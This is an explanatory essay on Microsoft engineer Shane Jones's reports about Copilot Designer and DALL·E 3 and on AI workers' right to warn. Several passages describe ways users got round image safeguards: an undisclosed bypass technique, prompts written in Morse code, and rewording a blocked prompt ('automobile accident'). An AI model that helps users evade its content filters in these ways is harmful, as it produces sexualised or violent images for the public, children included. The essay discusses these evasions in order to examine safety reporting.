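# Shane Jones's case in the debate over AI employee whistleblowing

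## What Shane Jones reported and what followed

Shane Jones is a software engineering lead at Microsoft. Between December 2023 and March 2024, he warned that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's public AI image generator, produced violent and sexualised pictures, and that its underlying model, OpenAI's DALL·E 3, was unsafe for public use. He first told his managers, then wrote to OpenAI, members of Congress, the attorney general of Washington State, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Microsoft's board. He published at least two of the letters. When GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, asked whether he considered himself a whistleblower, he said yes.

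A whistleblower, in the ordinary sense, is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an employer to someone able to act on it. Laws define the word more narrowly. The worker can report internally, to a manager, a company reporting system or the board; to government, through a regulator, a law enforcement body or a legislator; or to the public, directly or through the press or social media. Much of the argument over whistleblowing in AI companies is about which route should come first and when a worker may fairly move on to another. Jones used all three in just over three months to raise concerns about closely related products, and he wrote a dated letter at most steps.

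### DALL·E 3, Copilot Designer and the two companies

DALL·E 3 is a model that generates images from written descriptions, called prompts. OpenAI released it in October 2023 inside its chatbot ChatGPT and also offered it to outside developers. Microsoft built the model into Copilot Designer, the successor to its Bing Image Creator, and marketed the tool to all ages, with an Android app rated "E for Everyone".

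ChatGPT and Copilot Designer did not have the same safeguards, and part of the later dispute concerns that difference. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document on the model's risks and protections, describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI had filtered the most explicit images out of the training data. In ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 could refuse a request, and otherwise rewrote it before passing it to DALL·E 3. Classifiers (models that sort acceptable from unacceptable material) checked prompts, blocklists caught particular terms, and another classifier checked the finished image and could withhold it. Some of these layers are part of ChatGPT and do not come with the image model. Jones likewise told the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien, in *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*, that the "core issue" lay in DALL·E 3 but that ChatGPT's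 own safeguards already dealt with many of the problems he had found in Copilot Designer.

Microsoft was OpenAI's customer and effectively a part-owner, having invested $13 billion in the company, according to TechSpot. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft took a non-voting observer's seat on the board. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) reports that it kept the seat until July 2024. So while Jones was making his reports, Microsoft was distributing OpenAI's model, had a large financial stake in OpenAI's success, and could observe the meetings of the board to which Jones addressed his first public letter.

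Jones had no part in building Copilot Designer. He had been at Microsoft for about six years, and his job involved AI products for the company's retail customers. In his own time, he did red teaming, which means deliberately probing a system to find harmful or unsafe behaviour. Microsoft has staff who do this full time, and the company pointed out in a statement to TechTarget's *Microsoft whistleblower, OpenAI, the NYT, and ethical AI* that Jones was not one of them. Most of what he knew about the images came from using the tools, as a determined customer might have done. His inside knowledge was of what he had told Microsoft, when he had told it, and how the company had answered.

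### From an internal report to the FTC

The main record of what Jones asked for is his letter to Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), to which he attached most of his earlier correspondence. The first two dates here come from GeekWire. On 1 December 2023, Jones told his leadership team that he had found a vulnerability in DALL·E 3. They told him to file it in Microsoft's internal security incident system, whose staff closed the case and suggested he try OpenAI. On 9 December he sent the details through OpenAI's website but got no reply. His report to OpenAI fits none of the three routes well, because OpenAI was neither his employer nor a public authority, and the message was private.

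On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn, addressed to OpenAI's directors and to Microsoft as board observer. He urged OpenAI to suspend DALL·E 3 immediately, both in its own products and for outside developers. He also wanted a review of the model's whole development, beginning with the removal of harmful material from the training data, and thought OpenAI would probably have to retrain the model before releasing it again. He told his managers about the post and soon deleted it because Microsoft's legal department demanded it.

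On 30 January 2024, Jones wrote to Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith and Washington's attorney general, Bob Ferguson. He asked them to look into the risks of DALL·E 3 and similar image generators, and into how the companies that build and market them govern themselves. He also proposed a government system for reporting and tracking AI risks, with an assurance that employees could use it without retaliation. In February he met staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

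Jones continued to raise his concerns inside Microsoft while also reporting them outside the company. On 14 February he posted on an internal Microsoft forum that the company should take Copilot Designer out of public use while it fixed the product. He borrowed the phrase "we have to act" from a television interview about deepfakes with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The post drew more than 70,000 views.

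On 6 March he sent two letters. He asked the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee for two independent investigations and a review. One investigation would establish whether the legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete the LinkedIn letter. The other would examine why managers kept marketing AI products without disclosing known risks to consumers, including children. The review would cover Microsoft's system for reporting AI incidents.

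Jones's letter to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, was milder than some of the coverage implied. He wrote that Microsoft had refused to withdraw Copilot Designer, and had then failed to add warnings or raise the app's age rating to "Mature 17+". He asked the agency to help educate the public, especially parents and teachers, and hoped it would work with companies on clearer disclosure of AI risks. He did not ask it to open an investigation or to order Microsoft to take any of the steps it had not taken. CNN reported that he also posted the letter on LinkedIn, which made it a public disclosure as well as a report to government.

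### The disputed way around the filters

Jones's letters contain two separate allegations, which press accounts often conflated. In December he mainly reported a technique that let users bypass some of DALL·E 3's safeguards and produce violent, disturbing images. By March his main complaint was that Copilot Designer added harmful content that users had not asked for.

Jones described the technique privately to Microsoft and OpenAI. The letters he released don't explain how it worked. This is normal caution when the person who found a flaw believes it is still open, but it means outsiders can't test his claim. Both companies rejected the finding, and neither published its tests. Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated and that the techniques he shared "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generation products. OpenAI said that it had looked into the report as soon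 as it arrived and that the technique did not get past its safety systems.

Jones wrote that he could bypass "some" of the guardrails, while the companies denied a bypass of their safety filters or systems. In a product with several layers of safeguards, both statements could in principle be true. No public document settles the question. The public evidence consists of conflicting accounts from Jones, who was consistent over several letters, and the two companies, which had his details and an obvious interest in the answer.

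In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI-made images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media, and Jones told the legislators that this was the type of abuse he had feared. 404 Media traced the images to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel whose members used Microsoft's Designer tool to make such pictures of celebrities. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* later reported that Microsoft had strengthened the tool's protections. According to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*, Microsoft maintained that it had found no evidence that the images came from Designer. If 404 Media was right, people were getting forbidden images out of a DALL·E 3 product within two months of Jones's first report. But nothing published connects the images to his technique, and deliberate attempts to defeat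 a filter don't show what the tool does with an innocent request.

### Harmful images from harmless prompts

The allegation about innocent requests is much easier to check, because Jones gave the prompts. His standard example was "car accident". From that prompt alone, he reported, Copilot Designer produced images of a woman kneeling in front of a car in her underwear, and of other women in lingerie sitting on the bonnet or walking past. The prompt "pro choice" produced images of demons about to eat an infant, and of the *Star Wars* villain Darth Vader beside mutilated children. Jones sent Microsoft's board a link to an archive of more than 200 such "concerning images".

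The archive is good evidence that the failures happened but weaker evidence of how often, since Jones did not say in his letters how many images he had generated to collect it. Not all of his examples were unprompted. He also complained that the tool would draw teenagers with assault rifles when a user asked for teenagers "playing assassins" with them, which is more or less what the user requested. Whether a product open to children should comply with such a request is a fair question, but it is separate from why the tool would add lingerie to an image of a car crash.

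Other people got similar results. Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* reports that CNBC, which broke the story of the March letters, generated images like those Jones had described. In an opinion piece for Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, Avram Piltch reported that the prompt "Jewish boss" repeatedly produced antisemitic caricatures in his own trials. These results weaken the analyst Mark Beccue's objection, made to TechTarget, that the tool had been available for some time and "nobody else is saying anything about seeing this issue". Piltch had already published on offensive output from the same generator in January.

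CNBC's reproduction is compatible with the companies' January denials, which concerned the technique for bypassing the filters. CNBC got its images without trying to bypass them.

Jones's remaining evidence was OpenAI's own system card, which he quoted to the board, the FTC and his colleagues. In the passage he quoted, OpenAI acknowledged that benign prompts "could occasionally lead DALL·E-early to generate suggestive or borderline racy content", particularly in images of women. The card's examples include a person enjoying a picnic. However, "DALL·E-early" was a prototype, and OpenAI went on to describe a fix. When a classifier detects a racy image, the system runs the prompt again and uses the classifier to steer the new image away from whatever triggered it. OpenAI reported that the rate at launch had dropped to 0.7% on a set of prompts meant to provoke the fault, a figure Jones left out.

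The omission weakens the card as proof that the released model was still failing, but it does not clear Microsoft, because OpenAI's figure is for its own launch version and Jones was testing Copilot Designer, which had Microsoft's safeguards. The card does establish that the tendency was public knowledge two months before his first report. That supports his charge that Microsoft was marketing the product without prominent warning of a known risk. It also means that on this point he was drawing attention to a published fact and its persistence in one product, rather than revealing a secret.

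### What changed after March 2024

Microsoft changed the tool within two days of the March letters. By 8 March it was blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), as well as requests for children playing assassins with rifles, and it warned users that they could lose access for repeated violations. *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (The Decoder, 2024) gives these details, citing CNBC's reporting. A Microsoft spokesperson described the changes as part of continuous monitoring and adjustment. The timing strongly suggests that the letters or the coverage had some effect, especially as Jones had been complaining internally for three months. But CNBC's story and the letter to the FTC came out together, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell which of them prompted the changes.

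After Microsoft's partial fix, Copilot still produced violent crash scenes and copyrighted Disney characters. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reports that when CNBC typed "automobile accident" instead of "car accident", it got images of women in lacy clothing on top of wrecked cars. The site's own writer, Sean Endicott, found that Copilot refused the phrase alone but produced pictures when he included it in a polite question. None of his pictures were sexualised, but a handful of images is too few to show that the fault was gone. Together, the two trials suggest that Microsoft had blocked particular wordings and left the underlying behaviour largely unchanged, at least in those first days.

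Microsoft never took Copilot Designer off the market in response to Jones. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to comment further. There is no public sign that the agency acted on it, or that Microsoft's board opened either of the investigations he wanted. The FTC later pursued a broad inquiry into Microsoft, but *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) describes an antitrust case, and nothing links it to Jones. In March 2025, OpenAI introduced a more capable image generator than DALL·E 3.

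Jones kept his job at Microsoft. *Shane Jones*, the last available account of him, is one of a set of case studies released in March 2026 by the AI Whistleblowing Institute (AIWI), which supports AI whistleblowers. It describes him as still a principal software engineering manager at the company and still testing AI products in his spare time. His relations with OpenAI had improved. The company met him to discuss his concerns and later thanked him publicly for a separate discovery, that users could write a prompt in Morse code and obtain images the system would have refused in plain English. OpenAI acknowledged this filter bypass, which suggests that Jones is a skilled tester but does not confirm the technique he reported in December 2023. No later public statement by Jones about the Copilot Designer affair has been found.

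## Microsoft's case for internal reporting and Jones's reply

Microsoft's public answer to Jones was largely about procedure. In January 2024 it told GeekWire that it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended them to him, "so we could appropriately validate and test his concerns before escalating it publicly". It later added that it had encouraged him to use OpenAI's channels because his report concerned an OpenAI product. It said one of its senior product leaders had also passed his feedback to OpenAI, which investigated at once. In March Microsoft told TechTarget that it had arranged for Jones to meet product leaders and responsible AI staff. It said it had also suggested he create an anonymous user ID, which he agreed to share, so the product team could examine his prompts and try to reproduce the results.

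A company has good reasons to want employees to report problems internally first. The person who finds a fault may be mistaken, and colleagues with access to the system can check. If the fault is real, publicity may draw attackers to it before anyone fixes it. A worker who goes public may also reveal trade secrets unrelated to the danger. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* accepts that executives "rightly fear" this, but argues that a good internal channel lets a company tackle problems early and makes staff less likely to take documents elsewhere. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, told Transformer that well-run channels can stop small issues from becoming major crises.

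The trade-secret argument barely applies to Jones, because he mostly published his own correspondence and pictures that any user could generate. He also withheld the details of his bypass technique, although he announced that an unrepaired bypass existed. The argument about errors is stronger, since a reviewer at Microsoft could have pointed out, for instance, that the passage he kept quoting from OpenAI's system card described a prototype. But internal reporting has that benefit only if somebody examines the report and tells its author what they found.

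### Where his reports went

Jones replied that he had used Microsoft's internal channels. His managers had sent him to Report It Now, the company's security incident system. A staff member answered the same day that the team watched for threats to Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts, and that his report did not seem to affect either. The staff member told him to try OpenAI's website and said the case was being closed. Jones later gave the text of this response to GeekWire.

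The team's decision to close the case was reasonable given its remit, but it was a poor one for Microsoft as a whole because the team did not pass the case to anyone responsible for image safety. Microsoft was right that the report concerned an OpenAI model, but it was selling its own product built on that model.

Jones gave OpenAI much less time to respond. He submitted his details through its website on Saturday, 9 December, and published his open letter the following Thursday morning, after three full working days without a reply. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Jones published no details, and he thought the public was at risk in the meantime, but three working days was too little time to show that OpenAI's channel had failed. OpenAI later said that it had investigated immediately, which may well be true even though nobody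 wrote back to him.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which oversees the company's AI principles, was a more natural place for Jones's later complaints about Copilot Designer. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, he told the board that the office took reports through an email alias that reached five employees, and that senders received no tracking number and were not told when to expect an answer. After he had sent several reports this way, he wrote, a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team.

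If accurate, this is the most damaging detail in the letter, because it means a worker could follow the procedure correctly and still not reach the people able to fix the fault. The claim rests on Jones's word, and Microsoft has not publicly answered it, though the directors he was writing to could easily have checked it.

Jones eventually met with the product's managers. His internal post of 14 February also drew more than 70,000 views, and he mentions no attempt to take it down, which is to Microsoft's credit. By then the complaint was widely known inside the company, but Copilot Designer was still on sale with the same age rating.

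### The comparison with cybersecurity

Jones wanted Microsoft to replace the email alias with a system like the one he thought it already had for cybersecurity, where he wrote that the company had a "robust internal reporting, response, and training system". The AI version would log each report and track it from filing to resolution, and the staff who used it would be trained. This would have settled part of the dispute, because either side could have used a dated record of who received each report and what they decided to show whether the company's channels had worked.

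His praise for the security side was probably too generous, because even a mature system for logging reports needs managers who want to hear them. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, appeared before a congressional committee after a US government review severely criticised the company's security culture. Cybersecurity Dive reported that members repeatedly asked him whether Microsoft was changing that culture so that workers would speak up. According to Axios' *Microsoft says new protocols address whistleblower concerns* (2024), Smith argued that a new security programme would make it easier to do so, and said that security would count in every employee's reviews and pay.

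Jones also wanted a channel that no AI company controlled, and he told GeekWire that Microsoft's response was "indicative of why" he was campaigning for one. He had proposed a government reporting system to legislators. It could have dealt with faults in one firm's model that appeared in another firm's product, which neither company's channel handled well. He left the design open, including who would run the system and whether it could compel a company to respond. The EU launched a secure tool for AI whistleblowers in late 2025, according to Transformer.

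### The deleted letter

Jones's strongest complaint about how Microsoft treated him concerns the open letter to OpenAI's board that he posted on LinkedIn. He had written in the letter that the views were his own and not his employer's. Shortly after he told Microsoft about the post, his manager contacted him. By Jones's account, the manager said that Microsoft's legal department (Corporate, External, and Legal Affairs, or CELA) demanded that he delete it. The manager also said that CELA would email its specific justification very soon, but that Jones had to delete the post immediately.

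He deleted it but never received the email. Over the following month he repeatedly asked for the explanation and offered information that might help fix the flaw. In March he told the board that CELA still refused to communicate with him directly.

Jones is the only source for all of this. He heard about the demand from his manager and released no written copy of it. His account stayed the same from January to March, and he gave it to Microsoft's directors, who could have questioned the manager. Microsoft's statements to GeekWire and TechTarget do not mention the demand. In January the company said that it was "connecting with this colleague to address any remaining concerns". Jones replied that, as of five o'clock that day, nobody had contacted him to discuss them.

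Jones asked Microsoft's board to find out whether CELA had interfered with OpenAI's directors. At the time, a non-profit board governed OpenAI under a charter that states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", while Microsoft had a commercial interest in keeping DALL·E 3 available. Jones did not know whether Microsoft had delivered his letter to the directors or suppressed it to avoid bad press.

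The evidence for interference is weak. By Jones's account, the demand concerned a public post, and he does not claim that anyone forbade him to write to the directors privately. GeekWire still published the full text at the end of January. A company lawyer could also have had an ordinary reason to want the post taken down, since a Microsoft engineer was announcing an unfixed flaw in a partner's product. But that reason is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's later finding that the technique did not get past any filter. If that was so, the letter had exposed no flaw, and CELA could have told Jones that he was wrong. Its silence seems inconsistent with Microsoft's stated wish to validate concerns.

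CELA's involvement also bears on whether workers should trust internal channels at all. Microsoft's public page *How to report a concern* lists CELA as one of the places to report concerns. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department, because company lawyers must act for the company, not the person reporting.

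AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) gives figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that seem to support this advice. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, as had 95% of those in the agency's documented retaliation cases. But an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about, so workers who go quietly to a regulator will rarely appear among the retaliation cases. The figures show that reporting internally is risky, but not that a worker who reports externally first and is then identified fares any better.

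### Whether the channels failed

Microsoft and Jones could both be describing the same events accurately. A company can handle an internal report properly and reach a conclusion that the employee rejects, and the employee may then feel ignored. Whether Jones was ignored or disagreed with the outcome depends on which of his two allegations is in question.

On the bypass technique, Microsoft has the stronger argument that its process worked, though late. After the first team closed the case, someone passed the report to OpenAI, and both companies say they tested the technique and found that it did not get past their filters. The failure was in communication, as Jones was still offering to help fix the flaw on the day Microsoft told a journalist that the flaw did not exist.

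Microsoft has not said publicly that it tested the harmless prompts that produced harmful images, such as "car accident" and "pro choice", and found nothing wrong. Jones had sent examples to the Office of Responsible AI and discussed the product with its managers. He told the FTC that they refused to withdraw it and then did not add warnings, so he did get a decision of a kind. Managers may have judged, defensibly, that the images were too rare or too mild to justify removing a popular product. But nobody has published that reasoning, and Microsoft blocked several of the prompts within two days of the March letters, which is difficult to explain if it had already examined them and found them acceptable. More likely, the complaint had reached people who could act on it, but they had not considered it urgent enough to do so.

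### Whether publicity made the difference

AIWI says that Microsoft apparently updated the tool after public scrutiny, a cautious version of the inference that publicity works where internal reporting does not. The best evidence for it is Jones's February post, which contained two of the examples that Microsoft blocked in March ("pro choice" and teenagers playing assassins with rifles). Three weeks had passed after that post without any visible change.

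But the press coverage in March coincided with two letters from Jones, one to the FTC and one to Microsoft's board, and the letter to the board counts as an internal report. Publication also changed the risk, because thousands of people could try the prompts once CNBC had printed them. A company might block the prompts for that reason alone, without accepting that its earlier decision was wrong. The publicity also only got specific wordings blocked, and the product stayed on sale.

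Jones praised Google to Microsoft's board for suspending its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people in February 2024. Google did so after a public outcry, so his example also supports publicity over the internal process he was asking Microsoft to improve.

Commentators at the time disagreed about how much the case mattered. Tinglong Dai, a professor at Johns Hopkins University's business school, told TechTarget that Jones's concerns were valid and that Microsoft would have to spend heavily on moderating and testing its models. Davi Ottenheimer, a vice president at the startup Inrupt, thought it natural that Jones had gone outside the company, because Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team and no longer had "the internal mechanisms" for such concerns. That is an overstatement, since the Office of Responsible AI still existed and Jones had written to it. The analyst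 Mark Beccue doubted that others were seeing the problem but acknowledged that it fitted a known weakness of image generators.

Axios' *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws* quoted Stacey Lee, a professor of law and ethics at Johns Hopkins, who called whistleblowers "our early-warning system". The article itself was less enthusiastic, noting that some of the pictures Jones objected to, such as teenagers drinking, were easy to find on social media. It also noted that disclosures by Edward Snowden and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen had made headlines without substantially changing the industry.

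### What the companies promise now

Microsoft has since moved closer to what Jones asked for. In November 2025 Smith announced a "Trusted Technology Review" category in the company's Integrity Portal, where employees report misconduct. Staff can use it to report suspected breaches of Microsoft's policies on developing and deploying technology, anonymously if they wish, and the company's ban on retaliation applies. In his memo, which GeekWire published in full, Smith does not mention Jones and ties the change to reports that Israel's military had used Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

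Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) adds that the company updated its "whistleblower policy and process, including to address AI concerns" over the past year, but the passage doesn't give the new terms. Microsoft also reports that in 2025 it wrote incident response playbooks on 13 topics and processed more than 11,000 submissions to its security response centre. It doesn't say how many of those submissions were about AI concerns rather than ordinary security flaws, or how many came from its own staff.

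OpenAI was the first of the companies building the most advanced models to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, after a dispute over its exit agreements. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a much longer version issued that January, has a separate category for AI safety concerns. Its examples include a model "producing unsafe, biased, or misleading outputs that could cause harm". This category would cover most of what Jones reported. The compliance team tracks each concern and can take it to senior leadership or to a safety committee of the board. Employees may also go to regulators or to Congress without telling OpenAI first.

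AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company, but found no route of appeal and little evidence that the compliance team was independent of executives. AIWI also welcomed the deadlines of two business days for an acknowledgement and 30 days for an update, but OpenAI's text lists those deadlines under misconduct. The procedure for safety concerns has no deadlines, and OpenAI states that it is not a formal investigation. An OpenAI employee with Jones's complaint would therefore have a tracked report but no deadline for an answer. The policy would probably not cover Jones himself, as an employee of another company.

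Employees who go public have much less protection. OpenAI's policy addresses public disclosure only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law protects it in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports did not lead to appropriate action in time. OpenAI (2026) also forbids revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

Other companies have published less. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic both said they had policies but kept them private. The following month, Anthropic released a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. That policy probably wouldn't cover a complaint about lewd or violent pictures. But Anthropic committed to monitoring and reviewing how well the system works, which AIWI considered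 a first among frontier AI companies. AIWI found that, as of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their policies, although the EU's code of practice for AI gives publication as an example of a healthy risk culture.

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 illustrates that a published policy does not settle how a company will behave. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, treats the dismissals as proof that self-policing fails. One of the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside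 safety organisations. The researchers deny that their dealings with outsiders went beyond their job mandates.

Koch and his co-authors campaign for whistleblowers, and OpenAI has not published its evidence, so the facts remain in dispute. But OpenAI's policy makes this kind of conflict possible. It promises protection to employees who report to public authorities, and it also lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. An outside evaluator is a third party and usually not a public authority. OpenAI was in a similar position when Microsoft sent Jones there with his report.

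## The Right to Warn letter and how Jones's case differs

In June 2024, three months after Jones wrote to the FTC, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about the technology without punishment. The letter grew out of a dispute over the documents OpenAI gave departing employees to sign. It does not name Jones, and there is no evidence that his case influenced it.

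### OpenAI's exit agreements

Those papers contained a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticising a company, even on the basis of public facts. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, obtained one. Piper wrote, in a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging the agreement. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the shares or share-like rights they had already earned. Gizmodo reported that some people had only a week to decide.

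According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, OpenAI's departure terms seem to have included this threat since 2017. The public didn't know because those who signed could not talk about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. In May he wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He gave it up so that he would be free to criticise the company, but the confidentiality agreement from his first day at OpenAI still barred him from revealing its secrets.

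Piper's report came out on 17 May, and Sam Altman apologised the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he said that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then obtained company documents containing such provisions, and Gizmodo reported that some bore the signatures of Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Altman's signature makes his ignorance harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

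OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo would therefore keep the equity he had expected to lose. The company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual. Anthropic's severance agreements had contained similar terms. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

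### What the signers asked for

After the Vox report, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig approached Kokotajlo and later represented the group without charge. The signers argued that AI companies hold private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have little obligation to share it. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they said, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from doing so. They also thought that whistleblower law would not protect them because it focuses on illegal acts.

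The Right to Warn letter asks companies to commit to four principles:

1. **No gagging of criticism.** The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. **An anonymous process.** Current and former staff can raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation, and can verify that the process keeps them anonymous.
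3. **Open criticism.** Staff can raise concerns with any of those bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. **No retaliation for disclosing confidential information.** The company will not punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

In the fourth principle, the signers accept that once there is an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, staff should use it first. Until then, they argue, staff should stay free to go to the public.

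The letter's signers wanted workers to report internally before going public, and Microsoft wanted the same of Jones, so the two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. They disagree about what a company must provide before it can insist on that order. Microsoft pointed to its own channels, while the signers wanted a process that also reached people outside the company.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that it also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. These met part of the letter's request, since staff could raise concerns anonymously and the board had a role. But neither took concerns to a regulator or an independent body, so under the letter's test OpenAI's staff could still go public.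 That is probably still true, since OpenAI's current policy lets staff raise concerns with regulators but not with other outsiders.

### Jones and the signers compared

| | Shane Jones | The Right to Warn signers |
|---|---|---|
| Named or anonymous | Named | Seven named, six anonymous |
| Current or former staff | Current | Five current, eight former |
| Basis of the concern | Mostly the visible behaviour of a public product | Confidential knowledge of AI systems and safeguards, none of which the letter reveals |
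| Timing of the harm | Present: pictures the tool was already producing | Mostly future, up to human extinction, though the list includes misinformation and inequality |
| Company pressure | A demand that he delete a public post | Confidentiality agreements and, at OpenAI, a threat to vested equity |
| Remedy sought | Withdrawal of the product, or warnings and a higher age rating; investigations; a government reporting system | Four commitments from AI companies on how staff may raise concerns |

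Four of the five current employees who signed worked at OpenAI and stayed anonymous. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name but accused no one. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and had signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. Jones made specific allegations against his employer under his own name. He did not have a law professor's help, and AIWI knows of no other legal support that he received.

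### The four principles applied to Jones

The first principle, a promise not to silence criticism, mattered most to Kokotajlo but would have done little for Jones. It covers agreements and financial penalties, and there is no sign that Microsoft had him sign a non-disparagement agreement or threatened his shares. The legal department's demand that he delete his letter was an instruction, which the principle does not cover.

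Jones signed everything he sent, so a lack of anonymity was not his problem. The independent organisation in the letter's second principle would have been more useful to him. Jones could have sent it the details of his bypass technique, and someone other than Microsoft or OpenAI could have tested them. But the letter does not require anyone to log or answer a report, and Jones complained that his report had disappeared without an answer.

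The letter's third principle, open criticism, fits Jones's case best. In his LinkedIn letter, he told the public about a risk without revealing the technique. To object, a company that had accepted this principle would have had to identify the trade secret or other intellectual property that the post endangered. Microsoft would most likely have objected that Jones was announcing an unfixed flaw. The principle makes no exception for such announcements, though it probably should.

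Jones did not need the fourth principle's right to disclose confidential information to show that Copilot Designer was faulty. Anyone with access to it could type "car accident" and look at the result, and OpenAI had published the system card he quoted. Microsoft's handling of his reports, however, was not public. He gave a journalist the security team's reply closing his case. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, which also reached the press, he described the five-person email alias and repeated what a senior leader had told him about it. An employer could call these details confidential, but without them Jones would have struggled to show that Microsoft had been warned. They support his most serious charge, that the company knew about the problem and had no reliable way of dealing with it.

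The conditional rule would also have excused Jones's haste in going public about OpenAI's model. Microsoft had no known process of the kind the signers described, so he was free to publish from the start. If Microsoft had had one, he would have needed to use it first, but the letter does not specify how long a worker must wait for an answer.

### Objections to a right to go public

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, told the signers that they were making "a serious error". As Mowshowitz quotes him, Achiam supported some form of whistleblower protection but thought that disclosing confidential information from a leading AI company could be "outright dangerous", however good the motive. He argued that the letter would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged fit. He would have preferred a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

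The signers had tried to limit the danger. They called for trade secrets to be protected and for staff not to release confidential information unnecessarily. Under their proposal, a company could also end the freedom to go straight to the public by building the process they described. But Achiam had found a real weakness, because the letter gives nobody the job of deciding whether a process is adequate or has failed. In practice, the employee with the grievance decides. Jones's case also shows that a narrower right could achieve a lot, since it would have covered most of his evidence. That right would be much less useful to someone worried about an unreleased model, because the public can't test such a model.

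A worker may also be wrong. Microsoft and OpenAI say Jones was wrong about the bypass, but he had already made his claim public when they said so. Lessig, the signers' lawyer, compared the right to warn to fire alarms in schools. The comparison works for a warning like Jones's, where a false alarm leads to some embarrassment and a few days of testing. It works less well for a leaked technical secret, which nobody can take back. The signers' sequence addresses that risk better than the analogy does, because an independent body could check the claim before the public heard it.

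Self-interest is harder to screen out. A dismissed employee may want revenge or a settlement, and a safety researcher may want more money for safety research. But Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of his family's wealth, and Jones asked for nothing for himself in his letters. Motive also matters less when others can check the evidence, as CNBC did with Jones's prompts. The companies, too, have commercial motives for denying a fault.

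Achiam's other argument was about trust. He wrote that staff at the leading companies had always been free, with their leaders' support, to talk publicly about AI catastrophe as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. If safety staff claimed a right to disclose it, they might lose that freedom. Mowshowitz raised a related worry that companies might stop hiring such people.

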